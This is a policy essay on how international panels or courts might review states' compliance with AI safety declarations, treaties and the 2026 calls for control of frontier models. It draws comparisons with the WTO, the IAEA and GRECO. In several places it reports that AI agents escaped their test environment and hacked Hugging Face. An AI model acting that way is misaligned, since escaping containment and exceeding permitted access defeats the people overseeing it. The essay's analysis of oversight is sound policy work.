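# International bodies for reviewing national compliance with AI safety commitments

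## What an international review body does and which AI promises it could review

An international review body is a panel, committee or agency that judges whether a state has done what it promised. Governments have created such bodies for chemical weapons, corruption, human rights, nuclear material and trade. Some bodies use independent experts as reviewers, while others use officials from other member states, an arrangement known as peer review.

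Since 2023, governments have signed several declarations and one treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, the leaders of twenty states and the European Commission asked the members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution that would help check compliance, but they did not specify its powers. Some advocates of review would be satisfied with a panel that publishes advice, while others want a body that can issue orders backed by penalties. Sceptics doubt that the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, would accept either. To understand this dispute, readers need to know what reviewers do and whether anyone could review the promises states have made so far.

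### How a review works

Suppose a group of states promise to notify one another of every serious AI incident on their territory within thirty days. A reviewer would start by gathering facts, which diplomats call verification. It would read the notifications each state sent, then search company statements, press reports, court filings and tips from other governments for incidents the state left out.

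Next the reviewer compares the facts with the commitment the state made. This requires judgement about questions such as whether an incident was "serious" if an AI system broke out of a test environment but harmed nobody, and whether the thirty days run from the event or from the day the government heard of it. The vaguer the commitment's wording, the more the answers depend on the reviewer's opinion, and the easier it is for the state to reject them.

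The reviewer then publishes a finding on whether the state has complied, usually after giving the government a chance to correct errors. Finally, the reviewer follows up after a fixed period to ask what has changed. The Council of Europe's Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), for example, gives governments about eighteen months to report back on its recommendations.

A review can fail at any one of these steps, even if the others are done well. For example, excellent verification cannot make up for a commitment so loose that no fact could contradict it. Several of the AI texts discussed below contain commitments this loose.

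### The ladder of powers

Review bodies differ mainly in what their member states allow them to do. The table lists seven powers, from mildest to most severe, with one existing body for each.

| Power | A body that holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reports | Implementation Support Unit of the Biological Weapons Convention | Receives yearly declarations from states and circulates them, without checking them |
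| Ask questions | UN Human Rights Committee | Sends a government written questions on its record, then questions its delegation in public |
| Inspect | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Sends inspectors to chemical plants, private ones included |
| Recommend | GRECO | Advises a government on what to change in its anti-corruption rules |
| Rule | European Court of Human Rights | Issues judgments that the losing state has a legal duty to carry out |
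| Refer | Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Reports a state to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006 |
| Penalise | Court of Justice of the European Union | Orders a member state to pay, as it did with Hungary in 2024 |

Few bodies hold only one of these powers. The IAEA collects reports and inspects nuclear sites, but it cannot impose sanctions. It can refer a case to the Security Council, which can impose them but doesn't have to act. A body can also hold a stronger power without the weaker ones. The European Court of Human Rights issues binding rulings, but it relies mostly on evidence from applicants and governments and seldom investigates the facts itself.

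Unlike a recommendation, a binding ruling gives a state a legal duty to act, whether or not anyone can enforce it. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice found that Hungary's asylum rules broke EU law. Hungary did not carry out most of the ruling, and in June 2024 the court ordered it to pay €200 million plus €1 million for each further day of delay. When Hungary did not pay, the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary. The Commission could enforce the penalty because it already held money that Hungary wanted. Most international bodies hold no such funds. In the World Trade Organization, the winning state has to penalize the losing state itself by withdrawing trade concessions.

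### Keeping a promise and reducing a risk

Compliance means that a state's conduct matches its commitment. Whether the commitment makes anyone safer is a separate question, usually called effectiveness. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, according to *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* in The Straits Times. Suppose the United States had earlier promised other governments to make its companies test every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) before release. A reviewer would have had to find the United States in compliance, because OpenAI was testing. The break-in would still have happened, because it occurred during the testing that the promise required.

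The reverse happens too. A country with no frontier developers that forgets to send in its annual report is in breach, and endangers nobody.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep most of their treaty promises partly because most treaties require little beyond what governments would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the promises required little change. An AI review body that counts how many members have complied would also need some way of telling them when a commitment has fallen behind the technology.

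Most of the conduct that matters in AI is by companies. A body that reviews states has no standing to judge a pledge that a company makes to the public or to a government, because the pledge is not a promise from one state to another. Company conduct comes under review only when a state has promised to make the companies on its territory do something. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, each party must pass laws that bind its own chemical firms, and inspectors visit private plants to see the result. A body reviewing AI commitments would likewise spend much of its time examining national laws, whether the national regulator has the staff to apply them, and what the regulator does when a company breaks them.

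Commitments between states can be legal, as in a treaty, or political, as in a declaration that creates no legal duty. Most AI commitments are political. Reviewers can still assess a political commitment if its wording is definite enough and someone has the job of reviewing it. For example, UN members examine one another's human rights records in the Universal Periodic Review, and they look at a state's voluntary pledges alongside its treaties.

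### Summit declarations, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The first of these promises was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm and resolved to identify shared risks and develop policies in response, while allowing that national approaches might differ. Nearly 30 governments also agreed to set up a scientific network to follow advances in AI, according to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, conceded at the summit's opening that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise.

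It is hard to say what would breach the Bletchley Declaration. A government that passed no AI law could answer that its policy was still developing and that its national circumstances differed, and the signatories did not appoint anyone to ask for an explanation. Governments could hardly have promised much more given what was known at the time. The meeting's value lay in getting the United States and China to sign the same description of the problem.

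Later summits produced similar statements, but the signatories changed. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 drew participants from over 100 countries. Its signatories adopted the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the Canadian Prime Minister's Office circulated. The statement's priorities include making AI accessible, sustainable, safe and trustworthy. Neither the United States nor Britain signed, as BetaKit reported in *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China joined dozens of other nations in calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, but critics said the result was too generic to protect the public, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

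Vague wording does not always secure both American and Chinese signatures. The Paris statement of 2025 was about as vague as the others, but the United States did not sign it.

Two friendly governments with few differences can make equally loose commitments. On 12 November 2026 the British and Norwegian ministers for AI signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Cabinet Office. They "committed to explore collaboration" in areas including computing infrastructure, defence and the sharing of good practice on model testing between their AI institutes. A single meeting would arguably fulfil that promise. The ministers also included a clause under which the statement creates no rights or obligations in international or domestic law. The statement is sensible as a plan of work between colleagues, but it contains no commitment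 specific enough for a reviewer to check.

### The one treaty

In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union and best known for its human rights court. The first signatories included Britain, Norway, Israel, the United States and the European Union, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations.

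Under the Convention, each party must ensure that its public authorities, and private firms acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must also address the risks from AI in the rest of the private sector, and can do so by either applying the Convention's obligations to companies or taking other measures. Parties must also adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems.

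The Convention's exceptions matter for frontier safety. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition might bring in an internal test that ends in a break-in at another company, though a government could dispute this at length.

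A party with no risk-management measures at all would clearly be in breach. In less extreme cases, two lawyers could read the same national law and disagree in good faith about whether the party had complied, because the drafters left each party so much freedom to choose how to comply.

Unlike any of the declarations, the Convention names a body to receive reports, the Conference of the Parties. Each party must report to it within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the Convention to public bodies and private companies. The Conference can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the text, and it can help parties settle disputes amicably. On the ladder of powers, this amounts to collecting reports, with some capacity to recommend. The Conference has no inspectors, and it cannot issue a binding ruling against a party or penalise one. Each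 party must also set up independent domestic oversight, which leaves most of the checking to the state under review.

The Convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It then binds only the states that have ratified it. The Council's treaty office keeps a list of signatures and ratifications. A state that has signed but not ratified does not have to report to the Conference.

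### The two calls of autumn 2026

The declarations of late 2026 came after a summer of incidents like the one at Hugging Face and are more pointed. On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland carries 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission, since both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The other states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed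 at the launch, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

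These are requests, mostly addressed to others. The signatories themselves promised very little that they could later fail to do. As the Hindustan Times also noted, they did not set up an agency, make testing compulsory or say where the capability thresholds would lie. Some coverage made the Call sound stronger than it is. According to the German agency report carried by cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, the institution would set binding standards and carry out checks. The English text does not call the standards binding, and "enable verification" could mean anything from training national experts to sending in inspectors.

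Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is useful mainly for showing what powers such a body would need. IAEA inspectors enter nuclear facilities and measure the material there, and the Board can refer a state to the Security Council. The Call mentions neither referral nor any finding against a state. Convening governments when a model crosses a threshold is useful, and can be quick under the right meeting rules, but it serves more to alert governments than to review their compliance.

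Supporters had reasons to accept a text without fixed powers, which is easier for countries to join late. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, argued that the risks cross borders and that governments must keep looking for practical ways to bring more countries in, The Straits Times reported. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the proposal on the day of its launch, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

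Matthias Spielkamp, the director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the approach too slow because a world agreement takes years to negotiate. In the meantime, he said in an agency report carried by cash.ch, the EU and the US government could enforce existing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. He has a point about companies, because national law already applies to them directly. But he doesn't say what other countries should do if a government declines to enforce its own law against its national champions. International review would have to fill that gap.

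Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, participants signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which President Emmanuel Macron convened. It is a different document from the 2025 Paris summit statement. Three governments put the text online under slightly different titles: the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and, the next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

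The signatories were the leaders of six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), the heads of ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia), and four civil-society organisations and research institutes. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) gives this list from the Canadian prime minister's office. Five of the six states had already signed the September Call. The other fifteen states that signed that Call, including Germany and Singapore, were not in the first group at Paris but can still sign.

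The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting with the US Treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). None of those four countries is on the list of signatories, although Global News named Japan as an endorser in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* China did not sign either, nor did Google or Meta, as BetaKit noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

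The promises themselves are the most concrete so far. ABC Color gives the fullest account of who owes what:

- Governments, developers and researchers are to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, drawing on the existing international network of AI measurement and evaluation institutes. The evaluations are to cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control over AI systems.
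- The signatories are to publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats in a shared public repository, and to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents.
- Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers. Policymakers are also to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
- Developers are to disclose the known capabilities, limits and risks of their models, admit qualified independent evaluators, build in ways to shut the models down and strengthen their internal oversight.

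A reviewer could check much of this. Someone visiting Ottawa or The Hague could find out in an afternoon whether the government has a public repository or a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), so a government that has built nothing by 2028 could truthfully say it is still working on it. A deadline for each promise would have turned several of these aspirations into commitments that a state can visibly break.

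The signatories did not name a reviewer either. They agreed only to study the creation of a mechanism for international cooperation. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents, but that the declaration would not work without enforcement and people to follow up. The lack of follow-up may be easier to fix, because a small secretariat would need no treaty or penalties to ask the six governments every year what they have done.

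Even the participants did not all want a single approach. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews. Andy Burnham, her British counterpart, planned to raise the subject at the G20 group of large economies during Britain's presidency in 2027.

### Promises that only companies made

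The White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains commitments by six companies, not by the US government, although President Donald Trump also signed it. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Their commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but the measures are voluntary and have no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

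The arrangement may still turn out to be useful, since an outside auditor with real access could learn more about a company than any diplomat would. But the United States made no promise to another government through it. If one of the six companies dropped its auditor, no foreign state could accuse the United States of breaking a promise, and an international review body would have nothing to review. The same limit applies to the developers' half of the Paris call.

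Company pledges also depend on governments. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration was blocking American laboratories from giving early access to their systems to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. CNA reported the lifting of the block. A government can stop a company from keeping a promise to open its models to independent evaluators, so for foreign testing at least, the government's promise is the one that matters.

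### Scientific panels and the scientists' proposal

The United Nations already has an AI body whose name suggests review, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with forty experts who serve in a personal capacity. Their task is to gather and assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and to publish a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. The Panel released its first thematic brief on the same day as the September Call, and Guterres has described it as a source of evidence, according to Asianet Newsable.

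The AI panel is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses what scientists know about the climate and does not grade any country's emissions policy. The AI panel can conclude that current methods for containing AI agents are unreliable, but its mandate does not let it conclude that a particular government broke a promise to require better ones. The mandate is limited in this way because governments would have fought much harder over who sits on the panel and what it may publish if they had expected it to judge them. The panel's work therefore bears on whether commitments are effective rather than whether states comply with them. It could tell states that a commitment they are all keeping does little good, which a compliance committee is badly placed to notice.

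On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in an open letter for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to CNA, the body would set industry-wide containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents that would eventually become public. The signatories want frontier models to start out air-gapped (physically cut off from outside networks) and under independent oversight. They think voluntary industry commitments are not enough, and they want developers to adopt strict containment immediately while governments work on a formal regime.

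This plan is narrower than the September Call and easier to check. Reviewers can establish whether a machine is connected to an outside network, and over time they can use a registry to see which countries' laboratories keep having accidents. But the plan still oversees developers. For it to cover states, governments would have to promise to make laboratories on their soil meet the standard and to pass incident reports on to the registry.

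Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential danger. This objection is weaker against this letter than it would be against others, because engineers in aviation and chemicals use the measures it proposes, containment standards and incident registries, to deal with engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

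### Whether anyone reviews states now

No international body now has the general task of judging whether states keep their AI safety commitments. The signatories at Bletchley, New Delhi and Paris didn't appoint one, and the leaders behind the September Call were asking others to explore the idea. The recently agreed talks between the United States and China include no third party to assess either government. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has collected reports on AI risk management since 2025, but companies submit them voluntarily under a code of conduct agreed by the G7 group of rich democracies. The Conference of the Parties to the Council of Europe's Convention comes closest, but only for states that have ratified the Convention, which deals more with human rights and democracy than with containing frontier models.

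The European Union is a partial exception. Its member states have legal duties under the AI Act, such as appointing national authorities to supervise the rules, and the Commission can take a government that neglects them to the Court of Justice, the court that fined Hungary. This process includes every step of a review and can end in a penalty. But the 27 members accepted the system decades ago as part of a common market, long before frontier models were a concern, and it does not apply to the United States or China.

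## The case for panels that recommend but cannot order

The European Union could fine Hungary because Hungary had joined a system whose court can impose fines. No such court exists for AI safety, and few governments are offering to create one. Supporters of panels that only recommend do not see this as a great loss, because they think governments seldom break their promises on purpose and that a fine does little to help a government that misread a clause or lacks the staff to apply it. Such a government needs someone to point out the problem and help fix it, which a panel can do without the power to give orders.

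### Why states fall short

*On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, is the classic statement of this view. The two American lawyers, who had both served in government, start from the premise that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They call this a background assumption because they think nobody could prove or disprove it. It is unclear, for example, how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

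They do give reasons for finding the assumption plausible. Officials have no time to keep recalculating whether a treaty still benefits their country, so they follow the rule unless something important has changed. Governments also help write the treaties that bind them. Before the ozone convention of 1985, the State Department drafted the American position and nine other offices cleared it, from the space agency to the budget office. A text produced this way is unlikely to be far from what the government wants.

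A treaty also changes how other states react to the same act. If the Soviet Union had built a nationwide missile defence with no treaty against it, the United States would have responded with a defence of its own or some other limited move. Building the same system in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have damaged relations on every subject for years.

If most states mean to comply, most breaches must have causes other than bad faith. Chayes and Chayes point to ambiguous treaty terms, states' limited capacity to comply, and the time that change takes. For instance, trade rules prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their exports "voluntarily". It was debatable whether this arrangement broke the rules.

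Capacity matters most when a promise concerns private companies. Controlling what thousands of firms sell abroad is much harder for a government than ending its own atmospheric nuclear tests, which it can do simply by deciding to. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which both had export controls and presumably the will to apply them. Time matters too, because a treaty that requires a new regulator or industry standard will look badly neglected to anyone who checks after a year.

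All of this applies to AI. The summit declarations are vague, the signatories of the 2026 Paris call set no deadlines, and almost every useful promise depends on what companies do. A government could sincerely promise to test frontier models and then find that it cannot hire enough people who know how.

### Asking until the excuses run out

None of these problems requires a penalty. Someone with authority can settle what an ambiguous term means, and money or technical advice can make up for weak capacity. Where progress is slow, Chayes and Chayes rely on openness to pull national policy towards the agreed standard over time. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and would keep them for egregious cases. Downs, a critic of this "managerial school", writes in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that its members regard formal enforcement provisions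 as almost irrelevant.

Chayes and Chayes describe an alternative to sanctions that they call jawboning. Other states ask a government to justify its conduct, examine its reasons, reject the ones that fail and ask again. An honest mistake usually comes to light early, and the government corrects it. A government that is cheating eventually runs out of reasons and must either comply or openly defy the rule, and even powerful states find open defiance uncomfortable.

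The process depends on governments feeling that they must answer, and they usually do. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* gives the example of North Korea, whose government made a series of excuses and claimed full compliance even while refusing nuclear inspectors access. Most of the excuses were invalid, but a reviewer can at least check an excuse.

The main example in *On Compliance* is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. This one stood some 700 kilometres from the border and pointed northeast across Siberia. Soviet officials maintained that it tracked objects in space, which would have made it legal. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty. American officials raised the matter for years, sometimes at the highest level, and the Soviet government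 eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

Persuasion was not the only influence on the Soviet leaders, however. American negotiators also tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar. And the two governments dealt with each other directly, without a panel.

A less dramatic case in the same article may be more useful for AI. From 1954, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea. Tightening the limits achieved little, because nobody could easily measure what a captain released in mid-ocean. In 1978 they required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which kept oil out of the discharged water and were easy for shipping authorities to check. The tanks were expensive, but compliance came close to 100 per cent. A panel that tells governments their commitment is impossible to check, and suggests a checkable one, may do more good than a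 tribunal that punishes breaches of the original.

### Why governments might let such a panel look further

Supporters also argue that states accept deeper scrutiny when it cannot bind them. A government that joins a binding court risks a judgment that forces it to rewrite its laws or defy the ruling. It will therefore push for a narrow mandate and a broad national security exception, and have lawyers check every answer. The government has less to fear from broad questions if the panel can only make recommendations, because the worst outcome is an embarrassing report.

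Such a panel can also criticise conduct that breaks no rule. If a state kept its promise to require a test and a model escaped during it, a court could only find that the state had complied, while a panel could also recommend running tests on machines with no outside connection. Because AI changes faster than treaties, this freedom may be as valuable as the power to issue orders.

The argument describes a tendency with exceptions. The 46 members of the Council of Europe accept binding judgments on human rights, a sensitive subject for governments. But those states took decades to build that system, and they share a region and much of their law.

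### How a recommendation is supposed to work

Suppose a mid-sized country has promised to notify other governments of every serious AI incident within thirty days. The review of its compliance begins with a report that the responsible ministry writes about itself. Even this first step can do some good, because the official who drafts the report has to find out which companies have had incidents, and may discover that no law requires those companies to tell anyone.

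Suppose the ministry lists two incidents. Other governments and the panel's staff send questions, including one about a third incident that a newspaper covered in March. The ministry replies that the company thought it was minor. Experts then visit the regulator and the company and conclude that the government lets companies decide for themselves what counts as serious. They recommend a legal definition of a serious incident and a duty to report one. The government corrects two factual errors in the draft, and the panel publishes the report, otherwise unchanged, with the government's response.

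The recommendation does not oblige the government to change anything. If it works, it works through people inside the country. An opposition politician can ask the minister why companies are assessing their own accidents. The regulator, which has long wanted more staff, can attach the report to its next budget request and use it against the industry ministry, which had opposed a reporting duty. A judge deciding whether an older safety law covers AI incidents may find the panel's interpretation persuasive, though it does not bind her. Journalists can quote an official document instead of an anonymous engineer. Eighteen months later the panel asks what has changed and publishes the answer, so the minister knows from the start that the issue will come up again.

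Rivalry between ministries matters because, as Chayes and Chayes point out, a government usually contains both supporters and opponents of any treaty. Once a rule exists, officials presume that they should follow it, so anyone who wants to break it outright has to make a strong case. A published recommendation makes that case even harder to make. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai has also studied how treaties without formal enforcement provisions can be enforced domestically.

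This is also the method's main weakness. Where the press is not free and parliament does not question ministers, most of these channels are closed, and the panel has to rely on officials who already agree with it.

### The Trade Policy Review

The World Trade Organization (WTO), best known for its binding rulings, also runs one of the most regular reviews of national policy. Governments set up this review, the Trade Policy Review Mechanism, in 1988, during the negotiations that later produced the WTO. According to *WTO´s Trade Policy Review Mechanism* (Grammling, 2009), they applied it provisionally from 1989 and only to trade in goods. Its rules now take up just three pages of the WTO's founding agreement.

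Each review is based on two reports. WTO staff write one, after sending questions to the government and usually visiting its capital. The government writes the other, which gives its own account of its policies. All other members can read both reports and send written questions, and a large economy receives hundreds. The members then meet as the Trade Policy Review Body. A discussant, usually another country's ambassador speaking in a personal capacity, opens the debate, and the government's delegation answers. The chair makes closing remarks, and the WTO publishes the reports and the record of the meeting.

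Members changed the timetable in July 2017, and the WTO's *Trade Policy Review Mechanism as Amended by the General Council Decision* (2025) is the current edition of the rules. The WTO reviews the four largest traders, which include the United States and China, every three years, the next sixteen every five years, and the rest every seven, with longer gaps possible for the poorest countries. The European Union counts as one trader.

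The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* keeps the review separate from enforcement. The review is meant to improve members' adherence to the rules through greater transparency and understanding, and should not be used to enforce specific obligations, settle disputes or impose new commitments. Without this separation, delegations would say as little as possible, because other countries could use their answers against them in trade cases.

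Separating reviews from disputes also allows a broader discussion. A dispute panel examines only the measures another state has complained about, while a review covers all of a member's trade policies, lawful or not. According to the WTO's guide to the agreement, reviewers also consider the country's wider economic and development needs where relevant. Reviewers of AI commitments could similarly ask whether a country with no frontier developers needs the same testing institute as one with five.

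Even its admirers, however, consider the mechanism mild. Its members collect reports and ask questions, but they neither decide whether the government has broken a rule nor adopt formal recommendations. An AI panel based on this mechanism would also need to make recommendations, set a follow-up date, and move faster. A country reviewed in the month of the Bletchley summit would not have been reviewed again until the month of the second Paris call, and by then the AI models under discussion would have been completely different.

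### The proposal to borrow it for AI

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the clearest proposal to use the Trade Policy Review as a model. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that holds a yearly summit in Wuzhen, and its AI safety work involves people from both China and the West. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge lead its AI safety programme. Contributors to the paper included staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent and academics from Tsinghua, Southampton and Munich.

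The group wants regular, public assessments of whether countries and international organisations keep their commitments on rules, policy and development aid. It would link the results to a country's international reputation, partly to discourage powerful states from abandoning agreements when it suits them. It also proposes hearings on how international AI rules are made, so that poorer countries can object when others leave them out. For each of these three ideas, the group cites the Trade Policy Review as a model, alongside either the IAEA's verification work or the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights.

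Low participation is one of the group's main concerns. It cites a UN count showing that only seven countries took part in all seven of the main international AI governance initiatives of recent years, and that 118 took part in none. The group would therefore scale each country's duties to its level of development and technical capacity, and give poorer countries long-term help with regulation. This fits Chayes and Chayes's argument that countries often fail to comply because they lack the capacity to do so.

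But the group wants more than advice. It also calls for binding dispute settlement modelled on the WTO's system, and for a UN platform with some oversight authority that could gradually introduce treaty obligations. And it expects its reputation-linked assessments to strengthen enforcement, although the drafters of the Trade Policy Review barred its use for enforcing specific obligations. Governments might stop being frank if they expected their answers to be used in a ranking or a later case. The group does not settle who would write the assessments or how often, so it is hard to tell how serious this problem would be.

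Even so, the proposal is politically interesting because it shows that experts working in China, some at large technology companies, can sign a proposal for public review of states' AI commitments. Their support does not mean the Chinese government would agree.

### Scores from outside

The most limited form of review already exists, and no government had to agree to it. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores G20 members on how well they keep the promises their leaders make at summits. Its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) scored nineteen countries and the European Union on a promise to promote international cooperation on AI and to further discussions on how to govern it internationally.

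A member received +1 for both cooperating and furthering the governance discussions between September 2023 and May 2024, 0 for only cooperating, and −1 for doing neither. Eighteen members scored +1, including the United States, China and Russia. Argentina and Mexico scored 0. The average was +0.90, which the group also expresses as 95 per cent.

Argentina's score shows how the method works. Its government had co-organised a seminar on AI and web accessibility, held a regional conference on AI and digital sovereignty, and joined the consensus behind a UN General Assembly resolution on AI. The analyst counted the resolution as strong action on cooperation but found no strong action on international governance. Another analyst might have disagreed about governance, because the regional conference dealt with guidelines for regulating AI across South America. The General Assembly adopted the resolution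 without a vote, so by the same reasoning none of the nineteen countries could have received a −1.

The exercise is cheap and open, and anyone can dispute a score by checking its sources. But the analysts cannot question officials or see non-public information, and governments have no duty to respond. The scores are also very weak evidence of safety, since a country could earn full marks by attending the right meetings.

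### Whether recommendations work only when they ask little

Critics of the managerial school would expect a score of 95 per cent on such an easy promise. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom attribute high compliance largely to undemanding treaties and argue that deeper cooperation needs penalties. On this view, a panel that can only recommend will have many successes, but only with commitments that are easy to keep.

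Genuine difficulty in complying does not explain every breach. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a European agreement on air pollution, had clear terms and gave governments enough time, and governments with greater political capacity did not comply better than the rest. Some of the governments that missed their targets must have had other reasons.

The usual answer is that promises which start small can grow. The ozone convention of 1985 required little more than cooperating on research and exchanging information. Two years later governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase them out by the same date. Chayes and Chayes present this as a common pattern, in which treaties begin with light duties so that everyone can join, then raise them as experience grows. Growing scientific agreement about ozone damage helped a great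 deal. Governments don't yet have that kind of agreement about the dangers of frontier AI, and a panel that only recommends cannot create it.

The case for panels that can recommend but not order is most convincing for the many countries with few or no frontier developers. They first need fairly cheap measures, such as a definition of a serious incident, an office that receives reports, and a few engineers who understand them. Their governments have little reason to cheat, so advice may be enough.

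The argument is less convincing for a government that believes it is in a race. It may understand its promise, have all the staff it needs, and still decide that slowing its companies down would give a rival the lead. Chayes and Chayes allow for such cases. They compare most treaties to a speed limit, which drivers can exceed slightly without causing chaos, but they expect governments to demand stricter compliance where security is at stake. A late incident report is comparable to slight speeding, but after a secret training run of a dangerous model, other governments would want more than criticism in a report.

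Some proposals would make something valuable depend on a good review. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency that would monitor national AI rules, with a ban on exporting the most advanced AI chips to any state whose rules the agency had not certified. The ban would give governments a strong reason to listen to the agency, but also to hide their problems from its reviewers. The case for a panel without penalties rests largely on avoiding that incentive to hide problems.

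## The case for binding findings backed by penalties

A panel that cannot punish governments gives them little reason to hide their problems, but also little reason to make sacrifices. Supporters of binding rulings worry more about the lack of sacrifice, because the AI commitments that would reduce risk most are hard to keep. A government might have to hold back a company that is about to overtake a foreign rival, or keep a profitable model off the market for months.

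### Why a good compliance record can mislead

Downs and colleagues attribute high compliance largely to undemanding treaties. They compare counting breaches to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less can avoid making more mistakes by switching to easier pieces.

A better measure is what they call depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Some famous agreements look shallow on this measure. SALT II, the second US-Soviet arms limitation treaty, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what both governments already planned. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments had ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them.

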